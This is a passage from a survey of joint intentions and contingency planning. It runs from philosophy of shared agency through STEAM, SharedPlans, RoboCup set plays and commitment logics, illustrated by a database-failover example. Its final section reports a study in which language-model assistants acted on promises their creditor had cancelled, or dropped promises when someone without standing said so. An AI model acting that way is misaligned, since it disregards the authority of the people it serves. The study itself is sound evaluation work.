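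Rachar's answer to Bob's escape is less complete, because Bob might drop the extra commitment together with the rest of his intention. Rachar allows people to reconsider the whole intention, but only within the usual norm against dropping intentions for no good reason. Roth thinks Bob is excused from this norm because his condition no longer holds. Rachar has the better argument here, since the condition held when Bob dropped his intention, and Sue's intention lapsed only as a result. People are no longer bound by any intention they have abandoned, so the fact that Bob is no longer bound by his doesn't show that abandoning it was reasonable.

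His reply therefore answers the charge that "I will if you will" settles nothing, but it does not establish that Bob owes Sue anything. Roth remarks that someone who intends to cycle if it is sunny has no "commitment-to-the-weather", and doubts that the position changes when the condition concerns other people. A driver who plans to use side streets if the freeway is busy owes nothing to the people on the freeway. Rachar answers that his partners differ from this driver because each makes the intention depend on the other's depending on it. He thinks this mutual recognition could ground an obligation, but only with the help of a separate moral theory. A developer who wants Gate to owe Standby a closed path should therefore record that obligation explicitly.

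Rachar also assumes common knowledge of everyone's intentions, and works through the case of two people. If Gate wrongly believes that Standby has the matching intention, it may begin its part alone. In the shop, Gate would then close writes and Standby would not take over. If a plan for three members requires all of them to have the matching intention, any one of them can block it. The whole plan would be inactive if Watcher were down, even though the engineer could have declared the failure instead. The plan's text therefore has to state whose participation is essential.

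### When someone else makes the plan

All these accounts depend on the members' attitudes or commitments to one another. Salomone-Sehr (2023) argues in *How to be minimalist about shared agency* that people can act together without any shared intention. The central example is a ballet company of narcissists. Each dancer would rather have the stage alone and cares only about performing their own part. An authoritarian choreographer has designed the piece and told each of them what to do. Only the choreographer intends to stage the whole dance, yet the dancers are plainly performing together.

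On this view, people act together if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps explain why they all conform to it. Two people who each randomly decide to jump, and happen to jump at the same moment, don't qualify. A plan consists of a set of actions, a set of purposes, and a function that represents how the actions depend on one another:

> P = ⟨A, G, h⟩

Salomone-Sehr notes that contingency plans typically take effect when some purpose has not been achieved, so the function h must be refined to cover purposes as well as actions. In the shop, Gate acts when a purpose, a working main database, has not been achieved, while Standby's action depends on one of Gate's actions.

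The plan also has to work in the way its author meant. For example, a mother plans for her two children to clean their rooms and mentions this to their father. Her remark prompts him to make one child clean as a punishment, and the other child copies the first. Both rooms get cleaned because of the mother's plan, but the children are not carrying it out. Salomone-Sehr therefore requires the plan to specify how it will lead people to act, and to lead them to act in that way.

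Participants need very little awareness of the joint activity. They may intend only to do their own parts, like a worker on an assembly line who doesn't care what the factory produces. A vain soloist could even take part while deceived by the choreographer about the other dancers on the stage, although Salomone-Sehr concedes that this case is marginal. Participants also don't need to be obligated to do their parts. An experimental dance company that values artistic freedom may agree that nobody has to turn up or follow the steps. If everyone turns up and follows them anyway, they still perform together, which counts against Gilbert's obligation criterion.

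Salomone-Sehr writes about people, but the description fits many systems of AI agents in which one program, often called an orchestrator, divides a task among them. The agents may have no information about one another beyond what the orchestrator passes on. If the account is right, they can still carry out a common plan, whether or not they share an intention.

One may object that this stretches "acting together" too far, and Salomone-Sehr accepts that some of the remaining disagreement is about words. A more serious difficulty for contingency planning arises when a member is missing. If the other dancers failed to appear, the narcissist would happily dance alone. A Standby with the same outlook would take over without Gate, and the shop could again have two databases accepting orders. The account also allows for badly designed plans, since people in bureaucracies often carry those out together.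 The developer's original three rules might therefore count as a common plan, even though they allow split brain. When agents intend only their own parts, the planner has to specify the help, adjustments and fallback that members committed to the whole would have had reason to supply.

### The accounts applied to the shop

The table applies these accounts to the shop. The philosophers were writing about people, but "intends" here means only that a developer has set an agent up to behave in the corresponding way.

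| Account | What the shop's agents would need | May Gate withdraw alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Each intends the whole switch, fits its method to the others' methods, and has grounds to expect them to take part | The shared intention itself doesn't forbid it, but Gate may have a duty to meet expectations it has created |
| Gilbert | All three openly express readiness to be jointly committed to the plan | No, unless Standby and Watcher agree |
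| Velleman | Each intends the switch on condition that the others intend likewise, and tells them so | If it does, the others' conditions no longer hold |
| Roth | Each can act on a partner's decision without deciding the matter again | Yes, if circumstances call for it, but the others may challenge the decision |
| Rachar | Each has a matching conditional intention from the start, knows that the others have one, and does nothing to undermine theirs | Only for a good reason |
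| Salomone-Sehr | A developer or orchestrator assigns the parts, and the plan brings the agents to act on them | Nothing in the account forbids it, so the plan has to say |

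## How have AI teams been given joint plans for named events?

To make software agents work in teams, computer scientists had to turn the difference between ordinary traffic and Cohen and Levesque's convoy into rules for what an agent does when circumstances change. Their best-known designs date from the 1990s and were used by teams of agents that managed an electricity network, flew simulated helicopters and played simulated football.

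### The duty to tell the others

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes how a convoy could break up if its drivers had only individual intentions. Driver A leads, and driver B follows until he knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he may speed away without telling B, because a rational agent gives up a goal it believes to be impossible. Similarly, B may recognise a street and pull over to enjoy the scenery.

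The convoy can break up even if neither driver has discovered anything. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may drive on, thinking that B now knows the way. B may foresee this mistake and be reluctant to pull over, even if A would have stopped.

One repair is to treat the two drivers as a single agent that keeps its goal until they mutually believe that they have reached it or never will. (Mutual belief is like common knowledge, except that the belief may be false.) But if A alone learns that the goal is impossible, A has to drop it, and the pair no longer has a shared goal. The drivers could instead agree to drop the goal as soon as mutual belief is lost, but then any doubt about the partner would end the convoy.

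Levesque and colleagues therefore ask less of each member. An agent has a *weak goal* if it is in one of three states:

- It believes that the team has not yet achieved the goal, and wants the team to achieve it.
- It believes that the team has achieved the goal, and wants everyone to know.
- It believes that the team can never achieve the goal, and wants everyone to know.

A team then has a *joint persistent goal* to bring about p, for a background reason q, if three conditions hold:

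1. The members mutually believe that p is false now.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds, each keeps p at least as a weak goal, and they mutually believe this.

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* uses a later version with a fourth state, in which an agent has discovered that q is false and wants everyone to know that the goal is irrelevant.

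Suppose the shop's agents are partway through the switch, and p is "the shop is running on the standby database". Watcher discovers that the main database was never down and that only its own connection had failed. Watcher may stop pursuing the switch, but it may not simply go back to its sales report. It now has a new commitment to tell Gate and Standby, which lasts until they also know. Strictly speaking, the joint goal ended when Watcher gave it up, but the commitment to tell the others remains and keeps Gate and Standby from carrying on alone.

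The members must also keep working when they merely suspect that a partner has given up. Levesque and colleagues give two reasons why this is rational. An agent that is wasting its time can rely on its partner to say so, and the project would fail if everyone quit at the first suspicion. However, each member is committed to the whole action, not to its own part in isolation. If Gate learns that Standby cannot take over, Gate may refuse to close the path, just as nobody should try to lift a piano alone.

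This definition suits a team that is already pursuing its goal, but it has no obvious place for a trigger. Suppose the agents adopt the goal "if the main database has failed, the shop is running on the standby". Read as a material conditional, this is already true whenever the main database works, so the agents can't believe that it is false now, as the definition requires. Suppose instead that the goal is just to run on the standby, and that the background reason, q, is that the main database has failed. During a normal shift everyone believes that q is false, so the commitment lapses as soon as the agents adopt it. The background reason is better suited to ending a plan, and Levesque and colleagues suggest that q could cover an expiry date. Once all the members believe that the date has passed, they are released from the commitment whether or not they have achieved the goal.

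They also assume that a team can always reach the mutual belief it needs. Singh (1990), in *Group Intentions*, objects that this is impossible in most realistic settings, where messages get lost or arrive after an unpredictable delay. His second objection is about the structure of groups. A team of builders can intend to put the roof on after the walls, even though the wall crew will have left by then and doesn't care about the roof. Singh concludes that the duty to inform the others is a special convention that makes sense only for some groups. The shop example fits this conclusion only in part. Gate doesn't need to know whether Watcher has reached the engineer, but if nobody tells Gate that the plan is off, the shop stays closed.

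### Conventions for giving up

In this field, a *convention* is a rule for when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it must do if it drops one. A designer who specifies conventions separately from commitments can choose a convention that suits the task without changing the commitment.

Nicholas Jennings took this approach in industrial software. *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions* describes how he first built GRATE, a general framework for cooperating agents, and applied it to an electricity network and to diagnosing faults in a particle accelerator's controller. In *Specification and Implementation of a Belief-Desire-Joint-Intention Architecture for Collaborative Problem Solving* (1993), he then introduced a model called joint responsibility and used it to design agents for the electricity task.

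Joint responsibility consists of two commitments, one to the team's goal and one to a common recipe for reaching it. According to Tambe, Jennings requires the second because members who share only a goal may choose methods that cancel each other out. In the shop, for example, Gate might restart the main database while Standby was taking over from it. The two commitments are separate because agents should act differently depending on which one they drop. If the main database recovers before the takeover, the goal no longer matters and the agents should stop. If Gate's command to stop writes fails, the goal still matters and the agents should look for another way to stop them.

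In Jennings's system, one agent, the organiser, detects that the situation calls for joint action, assembles a team and obtains each member's commitment. Tambe notes that the system seems designed for about three agents. Grosz and Kraus cite it as a demonstration that explicit models of intention help agents that have incomplete information and face unpredictable events. Because the organiser recruits its team only after detecting the need, it can choose its partners freely, but in the shop it would have to ask for commitments during the outage, when one of the agents might not answer.

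### Plans with gaps in them

Planners can't fill in every detail before an event. Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans theory allows a group to have a plan while parts of it are still missing. A *full* SharedPlan requires a complete recipe and, for each step, someone who has a plan for it. Most groups have only a *partial* one. They may not yet have chosen all the steps, decided who does each step, or formed the mutual beliefs that a full plan requires.

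In one of their examples, Kate buys a bicycle that comes in a box with assembly instructions. She can plan to build it even though all she knows about the method is where to find the instructions. A contingency plan can be partial in the same way. "If the database fails, follow the recovery page in the manual" is a plan even for agents that have never read the page, provided the page doesn't depend on the failed database.

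When no agent has taken on a step, every member of the team, under the theory, intends that someone do it. This intention can lead an agent to volunteer, or to persuade or order another agent to take on the step. Grosz and Sidner's original 1990 version of the theory did not account for an agent's commitment to a partner's success. Grosz and Kraus added this commitment in their revision and called it *intending that*, as opposed to intending to do something oneself. It gives an agent a reason to help a partner, or at least to stay out of the way.

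SharedPlans also gives agents a different reason to communicate. Under joint intentions, Gate reports that the path is closed because it must announce the end of any joint step. Under SharedPlans, Gate works out that it should report this because it intends the takeover to succeed and Standby can't begin until it knows the path is closed. This takes more reasoning, but it also shows what the message should contain. For example, Gate might add the number of the last order it accepted, so that Standby can check whether its copy is complete.

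Grosz and Kraus did not intend anyone to run the logic directly, and it does not specify how an agent should detect during a task that a partner has failed to do its part.

### Helicopters that waited for a lost scout

Tambe met this problem while writing programs that each acted as one pilot in battlefield simulations, which the US military used for training. In one mission, a company of up to eight attack helicopters flies to a holding point and stops. One or two scouts go ahead to inspect the battle position, and the rest move up when the scouts report. At first, Tambe's group wrote a separate coordination plan for each occasion, such as "after scouting, inform those who are waiting".

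This was adequate for two or three pilots and few enemies. As the teams grew and human pilots designed harder missions, the plans repeatedly failed in exercises during 1995 and 1996. The group first added more special-case plans, but it could write a plan for a failure only after seeing that failure happen. Tambe then built STEAM, a set of 283 general rules for teamwork that every pilot has. The table lists some of the failures alongside what pilots do under STEAM.

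| What went wrong | What the pilots do under STEAM |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off a fight and flew home alone | The commander tells the company before ending the fight |
| The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited for its report indefinitely | The company infers that nobody can scout, finds no substitute and returns to base |
| The orders gave nobody the job of scouting | Another group in the company volunteers |
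| One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without saying so, and the company planned a needless detour | The pilot announces that the detour is irrelevant |
| Interference on a shared radio channel drowned out a commander's first message, and the company never started | The commander repeats the message if no answer comes in time |

STEAM distinguishes what a pilot does alone, such as hiding behind a hill, from *team operators*, which are activities of the whole team or part of it. The leader broadcasts a request to start a team operator, and the activity begins once all the others have confirmed in turn. A pilot that learns the activity is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant ends it by broadcasting this.

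In STEAM, a trigger can be written as one of these endings. "Fly the planned route" is a team operator that becomes unachievable when a pilot sees enemy tanks. The pilot announces that the route is over, that evasion is next, and where the tank is, instead of swerving off alone. When human experts asked for this detour, the developers had to program the evasive manoeuvres, but to coordinate them they only added one condition for ending the old activity. The shop could similarly make "Run on the main database" a joint activity for the whole shift, and 30 seconds of silence would make it unachievable and start the switch. The agents would then be committed to a joint activity from the start, whereas the joint persistent goal gave them no commitment while the plan was dormant.

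To detect the loss of a member, a STEAM team records how each activity depends on its roles. There are three basic relations:

> AND: the activity succeeds only if every role is performed
>
> OR: the activity succeeds if at least one role is performed
>
> dependency: one member can perform its role only if another performs theirs

Waiting for the scouts is an AND task because it requires both scouting and waiting, so the team can't achieve it if it loses its only scout. Flying in formation is an OR task, so the team can continue after losing a follower, but it must replace a lost leader because everyone depends on that role.

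The shop illustrates the replacement procedure. The switch requires both Gate's and Standby's roles to be performed. Suppose Gate crashes just after Watcher declares a failure, and Watcher and Standby also have the password that stops writes.

1. Each surviving agent looks for candidates with the right capabilities, and finds Watcher and Standby.
2. It rules out any candidate whose present role is already critical. This excludes Standby, because the switch can't succeed without a takeover.
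3. Watcher announces that it is taking over Gate's role.
4. Watcher drops any lesser duty that conflicts with the new one, such as the sales report.

If no candidate remains, the team declares a complete failure, which for the helicopters means flying home together. The repair is a joint activity, so no agent goes home or takes over a role without telling the others.

Watcher can safely substitute for Gate because two agents closing the same path does no harm. Substituting for Standby would be more dangerous, because Standby might only be out of contact, and the shop would then have two new main databases. Tambe's pilots rarely had to worry about this, since they treated a destroyed helicopter as a lost member.

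### When is a message worth sending?

A team that announces the start and end of every activity sends a great many messages, and on a battlefield each one may help the enemy. STEAM therefore includes a rule for staying silent. Suppose a pilot learns that an activity is over. Let B be the benefit to the team of ending it, C<sub>c</sub> the cost of a message, τ the probability that the others don't already know, and C<sub>mt</sub> the cost of the confusion if they don't. The expected values are:

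> send: B − C<sub>c</sub>
>
> stay silent: B − τC<sub>mt</sub>

The pilot should send the message only if τC<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub>. In clear weather the pilots don't announce each landmark they pass, because everyone can see it and missing one does little harm. They do announce tanks, even though the others have probably seen them too, because a mistake would do a lot of harm.

The pilot may also be unsure whether the event really ends the activity. Let δ be the probability that it does, and C<sub>n</sub> the nuisance of stopping the team for nothing. The condition for sending becomes:

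> δτC<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub> + (1 − δ)C<sub>n</sub>

In an invented example, Watcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the main database has failed (δ = 0.5) and an 80% chance that the others don't know (τ = 0.8). The costs are 100 for confusion, 1 for a message and 50 for a needless stop. The left side is 40 and the right side is 26, so Watcher should declare a failure. If the cost of a needless stop is 100 instead, the right side rises to 51 and Watcher should not declare a failure. For such cases, STEAM also has a message that warns of a *threat* to the activity without ending it. In practice, STEAM's pilots used only the values low, medium and high, and their designers supplied the costs.

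Tambe compared three versions of the team. "Balanced" pilots followed the rule, "cautious" pilots always communicated, and "reckless" pilots communicated only when confusion would do serious harm. He ran teams of four through six variations of the attack mission, with changes such as poor visibility or a higher penalty for radio messages. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission in all six, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The cautious team could no longer run in real time with more than six pilots on one computer. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions, because one pilot failed to pass on a fact the others needed.

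In a second mission, armed escorts met transport helicopters and protected them on the way to a landing zone. The reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, fewer than the balanced team sent. When Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point, only the balanced team coped. A team that communicates too little can therefore look efficient until something runs off schedule.

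These runs compare ways of communicating and don't measure how much role monitoring and replacement add. The evidence for those is weaker. Tambe reports that STEAM avoided almost all of the earlier breakdowns in benchmark runs, and that human pilots gave favourable evaluations in about ten large exercises. All of STEAM's 283 rules worked unchanged in the transport mission, but a football team could use only 110 of them, partly because its players could not tell when a teammate had failed.

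### Agreements made in the locker room

Tambe concluded that coordination plans made in advance are too rigid for a changing environment. Stone and Veloso disagree in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (1999). They worked on simulated robot football, where a team can talk freely before the match and at half-time but hardly at all during play. All 22 players share one channel, and each player can hear only one message every fifth of a second. If everyone talked as fast as possible, a player would hear one message in 42. Players must also act ten times a second, so a round of requests and confirmations takes too long.

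Stone and Veloso's players instead make a *locker-room agreement*, a set of team rules that every player memorises before the match. It defines several formations, each a list of roles such as left midfielder, and players can swap roles. It also specifies when the team changes formation. The team starts with four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards. If it is behind by at least as many goals as there are minutes left, it changes to an attacking formation with four forwards. If it is ahead by that margin, it changes to a defensive one with eight defenders. Every player can follow the score and the clock, so they can all switch at the same moment without sending messages.

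The agreement also contains *set plays*, which are small joint contingency plans. Each has a trigger, a list of roles, and for each role an action and a condition for stopping. A corner kick runs as follows:

1. The simulator's referee announces the corner, and every player hears the announcement.
2. Each player works out who takes which of the five roles in the set play. The agreement prescribes the assignment with the smallest total distance between the players' usual positions and the five places they must fill.
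3. The chosen players move to their places. A special procedure guarantees that someone takes the kick, but the play can go ahead if another place is empty.
4. The kicker chooses a pass, perhaps according to where the opponents are standing. The receiver passes the ball on or shoots. One player stands further away, in case somebody misses a pass or shoots wide.
5. Each player returns to its normal role once it has kicked the ball successfully, or when a fixed time has run out.

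The rule in the second step keeps two players from going to the same place. Suppose a midfielder's usual position is 20 metres from the near post and 12 from the edge of the penalty area, and a forward's is 10 metres from the post and 8 from the edge. If each went to the nearest place, both would go to the edge. The total distance is 28 metres if the midfielder takes the post and the forward takes the edge, and 22 if they swap, so the forward takes the post. Each player can work this out alone and get the same answer, as long as they agree on which formation the team is using.

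Players may disagree about the current formation, since one can miss a cue. Each message therefore includes the formation the sender believes is current and when the team adopted it, and any player with older information updates it. Stone and Veloso tested this by having one player change the formation with a single announcement. When the goalkeeper did so from the far end of the field, fewer than half of the team heard it directly. The whole team still switched in 3.4 seconds on average, and in almost 24 seconds at worst.

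To test the set plays, a team that used them played an otherwise identical team that did not. Each comparison ran for 38 ten-minute games because results vary a great deal from game to game.

| Team playing against the standard team | Won | Lost | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| With set plays only | 28 | 5 | 187–108 |
| With flexible positions only | 26 | 6 | 157–87 |
| With both | 34 | 1 | 223–82 |

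The standard team had fixed positions and no set plays. In this domain, plans made in advance gave a clear advantage with almost no communication. However, the experiment compares set plays with having no plan for such moments, not with negotiating as STEAM's pilots do.

At the 1997 RoboCup tournament, the team reached the semi-final and lost 6–0 to the eventual champion. Near the end, the players switched to the attacking formation, as they had agreed to do if they were losing. Stone and Veloso think the score might have been closer if they hadn't. The trigger worked, but the response was wrong for an opponent that strong. In the match for third place, the team scored from its corner-kick plan and then lost 2–1 in extra time to a team from Tambe's institute.

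The two designs differ partly because their tasks differ. A referee announces a corner to every player, but nobody announces to the team that a scout has crashed. A footballer who acts on outdated information may waste a run, so Stone and Veloso made it a principle that players never stop to wait for a reply. The shop can't adopt that principle, because a Standby that doesn't wait for Gate may cause split brain. It can use the rest of the locker-room agreement for the parts of the plan that are known beforehand, and something like STEAM's monitoring for the loss of a member.

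### What language-model teams keep

In recent work, Zhu and colleagues name joint intentions, SharedPlans and STEAM among the foundations of GenCoord. Its agents are still obliged to do specified work for each other, but they use fixed program checks to confirm that a partner has done it. Each team has two agents, so no third agent can take over if one is lost.

They also describe several other designs for language-model agents that work in simulated or physical environments. In some, the agents decide what to do by talking to each other. In another, a central program assigns tasks and receives reports from the robots, much as STEAM relies on a leader to settle disagreements. Communication overhead matters again, because one model has to generate each message and another has to process it before the agents act.

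Conversation lets agents discuss events that no designer foresaw. But it doesn't by itself oblige an agent that privately finds the goal impossible to tell the others, which is the duty that Levesque and colleagues put at the centre of teamwork. The agent will tell them only if its instructions or training lead it to. Other recent work leaves out the joint commitment. Tensor-Coord, for example, treats a joint plan as the collection of the individual plans.

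A developer can easily give a language-model team a locker-room agreement by putting the same text into every agent's instructions. The football players' agreement, however, was part of a program that tested the score, the clock and the referee's messages throughout the match. If Watcher has the shop's plan only as a paragraph in its instructions, no such test runs unless the developer adds one or Watcher sets one up.

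## How can the plan be written so that a machine can check it?

If the shop's agents have their plan only as a paragraph of text, no program can tell whether they have kept to it. A checker needs each duty in a fixed form, with a condition and a result that it can look up in a log. Researchers on multi-agent systems often use a notation from Munindar Singh, the critic of joint intentions mentioned earlier:

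> C(x, y, p, q)

The debtor x owes the creditor y the result q if p holds. One line of the shop's plan would be:

> C(Gate, Standby, Watcher has declared a failure, the write path is closed)

This line doesn't refer to what Gate believes or intends. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio, 2011) describes this as one of the approach's strengths, because nobody has to inspect the agents' mental states.

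### The life of a commitment

A commitment changes state as events occur. The table follows the line above through the states it can reach.

| State | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Created | Gate has taken on the duty, and Watcher has declared nothing |
| Activated | Watcher has declared a failure, so Gate now owes a closed path |
| Fulfilled | The path is closed |
| Violated | Ten seconds have passed since the declaration, and the path is still open |
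| Released | Someone entitled to cancel the duty has done so |
| Expired | The shift has ended without a declaration |

The line as written omits the ten-second deadline and the expiry at the end of the shift. Without a deadline, Gate could never violate its commitment, because it could always close the path later. The deadline belongs in q ("the write path is closed within ten seconds") and the expiry belongs in p ("Watcher has declared a failure before the shift ends").

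In the log, the commitment becomes active when Watcher declares a failure. Gate treats it as active only once it concludes that Watcher has declared one, which may happen later or not at all. If the message never arrives, the checker will report that Gate violated a commitment it didn't know was active.

The main duties in the shop's plan come to six lines:

1. C(Watcher, Gate, the main database has not answered for 30 seconds, Watcher declares a failure)
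2. C(Watcher, engineer, the main database has not answered for 30 seconds, Watcher alerts the engineer)
3. C(Gate, Standby, Watcher has declared a failure, Gate closes the path and confirms within ten seconds)
4. C(Standby, Gate, Gate has confirmed, Standby takes over)
5. C(Watcher, engineer, Gate has not confirmed in time, Watcher calls the engineer again)
6. C(Standby, engineer, ⊤, the copy is never more than five seconds behind)

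The symbol ⊤ stands for a condition that is always true, so line 6, Standby's duty to prepare, is active from the start of the shift.

This format already allows a simple check before the shift begins. The result in line 1 is the condition in line 3, and the result in line 3 is the condition in line 4. A program can search the list for any condition that no agent produces or observes. If someone deleted line 1, for example, Gate would be waiting for a declaration that no agent was required to make.

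### "If" does not mean "after"

Suppose Standby takes over before Gate has confirmed anything. The shop now has two databases accepting orders, but Standby has not violated line 4, and a checker would record only that it had delivered its result early. Marengo and colleagues point out that a conditional commitment does not fix the order of its two parts, and the debtor can bring about q even if p does not hold.

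Many ordinary commitments depend on order. One of their examples is an insurance company that commits to reimbursing a patient if the patient obtains approval before the treatment. They propose to put the order inside the result:

> C(x, y, ⊤, a before b)

Here x owes y both a and b, in that order. Naming a debtor also settles who is to blame when the steps happen out of order. If a rule requires only that a physician's referral precede a surgeon's procedure, and the surgeon operates without one, it is unclear whether the physician should have made the referral sooner or the surgeon should have waited.

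The formula needs changes to fit the shop. If Standby owed Gate "path closed before takeover" under the condition ⊤, it would owe a takeover on every shift, even when the main database works. Replacing ⊤ with Watcher's declaration solves this, but Standby would still owe a closed path, which only Gate can deliver. Marengo and colleagues say that an agent has *control* over a result if it can bring the result about through its own actions and the commitments that others owe it. They call a commitment *safe* if its debtor has enough control to guarantee that it can fulfil it. Standby has control over the path only through line 3, Gate's commitment to close it. If Gate crashed, Standby would be right to remain a copy, but doing so would break its own commitment.

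The same paper offers a second tool that suits this case better. The designer can write a constraint on the whole interaction, such as "no takeover until the path is closed", in a logic for describing the order of events. This constraint doesn't require a takeover to happen. It also applies to results rather than particular actions, so it would still hold if Gate later acquired a second way to close the path.

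Marengo and colleagues want agents to remain free to break a constraint and face a penalty. They object to building the order into the actions themselves because this makes the rule hard to find or change and takes the choice away from the agent. Taking the choice away seems right for a takeover, since a penalty for Standby would not repair two conflicting sets of instructions. The developer would do better to write a takeover command that cannot run without Gate's confirmation, and to keep the constraint as well so that the rule stays visible.

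### Nobody can promise for Gate

The developer can type "Gate" in the debtor's place even if Gate has agreed to nothing, and the notation has no place to record consent. Promise theory, an approach to systems of independent agents, starts from consent. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) gives its basic rule as "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself."

A promise in this theory is an agent's declaration of what it intends, not a guarantee or an obligation. It affects another agent only once that agent promises to accept it, and only where the offer and the acceptance overlap. If Watcher promises to send its declarations by email and by direct message, but Gate has promised to read only direct messages, the emails have no effect on Gate.

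Burgess writes a promise of b on condition c as b|c. His example is a promise to read a book by Monday if the book arrives. He regards such a promise as incomplete, and without force, until someone has also promised the condition. Standby's promise to the engineer to take over if Gate closes the path therefore needs three additions:

1. Gate promises Standby to close the path.
2. Standby promises Gate to accept and act on its confirmation.
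3. Standby lets the engineer know that it is relying on Gate for this.

With these in place, the engineer can treat Standby's promise as roughly unconditional, though it is less certain than if Standby had closed the path itself.

A contingency plan also needs a promise about its trigger. Burgess describes this promise in two ways, as a promise that the condition will be true and as a promise of information about its state. Only the second makes sense for a trigger, because no agent can sensibly promise that the main database will fail, but Watcher can promise to report whether it is answering. By this standard, if every agent has promised its response but none has promised to watch for the event, the plan does not yet commit any agent to act. The promises also don't show whether an agent is able to carry them out.

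Burgess adds that when one agent's promise depends on another's, the whole chain takes at least as long as its slowest member, and may take as long as all of them together. The shop's steps have to happen in order, so the developer should plan for the sum of their times. Burgess also points out that an agent that samples its surroundings at intervals can't observe anything that changes faster than it samples. If Gate reads its messages every 15 seconds, it will sometimes miss a ten-second deadline.

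In promise theory, each agent judges by its own clock whether another has kept a promise. Gate may measure its confirmation time as nine seconds while Standby measures eleven, so the plan should specify whose clock counts. Burgess's argument is theoretical, and is useful here as a list of things to look for in a plan. Singh's notation remains more useful for assigning blame, because a promise that creates no obligation can go unkept without anyone violating a duty.

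### Three pairs do not make a group

Each of the six lines connects two parties. Even if all of them consent, the list doesn't show whether the agents have committed themselves as a group. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) proposes a logic that can distinguish a group's joint commitment from a set of commitments between pairs. It represents commitments as shapes, where a point is one agent's commitment, a line between two points is a pair's joint commitment, and a filled triangle is the joint commitment of three agents. Larger groups need shapes with more dimensions.

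In their example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party. If all three agree in a group chat, the triangle is filled. If each pair agrees in separate messages, the triangle has three sides but is empty inside. Each person has told the other two that they will come, but the three have made no joint commitment. The shop's developer can likewise send each pair of agents its own part of the plan or put the whole plan where all three agents can see it.

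The shapes also distinguish silence from refusal. If Carla says she can't come, she is still part of the triangle, and the others can rely on her commitment to stay away. If she never replies, the drawing has no point for her, only the line between Alex and Baldo. In a log of completed actions, a Watcher that has declined its role looks the same as one that has crashed, since neither declares anything. But the others can plan around a refusal, whereas a silent Watcher may come back and act.

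In another version of the party, Baldo comes only if Carla does, and Carla comes only if Baldo does. The drawing then has two triangles that share Alex's point. In one triangle all three come, and in the other only Alex does. The logic rules out Baldo or Carla coming without the other, but it doesn't determine which triangle occurs. This is close to Roth's complaint that "I will if you will" leaves both outcomes open.

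The central formula is D<sub>G</sub>φ, meaning that the group G is jointly committed to φ. It is true in a given configuration if two conditions hold:

1. Every member of G is present in that configuration.
2. φ is true in every configuration that contains the same points for the members of G.

The statement φ must concern only members of G, so Gate and Standby can't jointly commit to Watcher calling the engineer. This restriction extends Burgess's rule from single agents to groups.

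Cignarale and Rincon Galeana also describe how commitments change. Agents restate their commitments, individually or together, and any they don't restate lapse. Another operation shows which commitments the remaining agents would keep among themselves if one agent dropped out. The developer could use it to check whether Gate and Standby would still have a plan without Watcher.

The logic's designers show that its proof rules are sound and complete, but they have not tried it on working agents, and two features limit its use as a checker. First, it has an axiom that if a group is committed to φ, then φ is true. The logic therefore assumes that agents keep their commitments, leaving unfaithful agents for future work, but a checker is needed largely to catch agents that break them. Second, the language has no operators for time, so it can't express a ten-second limit. The logic is more useful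 when designing the plan, to see which groups have a commitment of their own, than during an outage.

### Who may cancel?

For Gilbert, a member needs everyone's agreement to withdraw from a joint commitment, whereas in Singh's notation the creditor alone can release the debtor. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, call the power to release *standing* and give it to the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide the matter, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. Rank does not confer standing, so a manager has none over a promise to a subordinate unless the policy grants it.

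Under this definition, the shop's list has a mistake. Only the engineer is supposed to be able to cancel, but the creditor in line 3 is Standby, so Standby could release Gate. The definition allows a policy to give others standing, but not to take it away from the creditor. One solution is to add a line in which Gate also owes the closed path to the engineer, and a policy that lets the engineer release Gate from both commitments. If Standby then gave up its own claim, Gate would still owe the path to the engineer.

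Wei and colleagues tested whether language models consider who has the standing to cancel a request. In their simulated workplace chat, a team member such as Alice asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, for example to book a room when the agenda is final. The assistant promises to do it. The cancellation that follows may come from Alice, a colleague she has named to decide, another colleague, her manager or a bot. It may be direct, a hint, a second-hand report ("Alice told me she doesn't need it") or a claim that the action is impossible. In one version, Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all. The condition comes true after one or twenty further steps of unrelated chat.

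There were 15 such situations. The researchers combined them with eight kinds of promise, three wordings, two lengths of delay, and the presence or absence of a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel. That makes 1,440 episodes, of which they used 1,080 for the results. They counted two errors separately, because an assistant that never drops a promise avoids one error, and an assistant that always drops it avoids the other:

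- *Override* means carrying out a promise after someone with standing has released it.
- *Unauthorised release* means dropping a promise, without asking the creditor, because someone without standing said so.

The first two columns of results below are for runs without the policy. Accuracy is the share of episodes that the model handled correctly, which in some cases includes telling the creditor what happened.

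| Model | Acted after the creditor's own direct cancellation | Dropped the promise for a peer or bot without standing | Accuracy without policy | Accuracy with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 18% | 32% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39% | 19% | 36% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 61% | 25% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 64% | 35% | 63% |
| gpt-6-luna | 8% | 58% | 29% | 49% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 28% | 50% | 81% |

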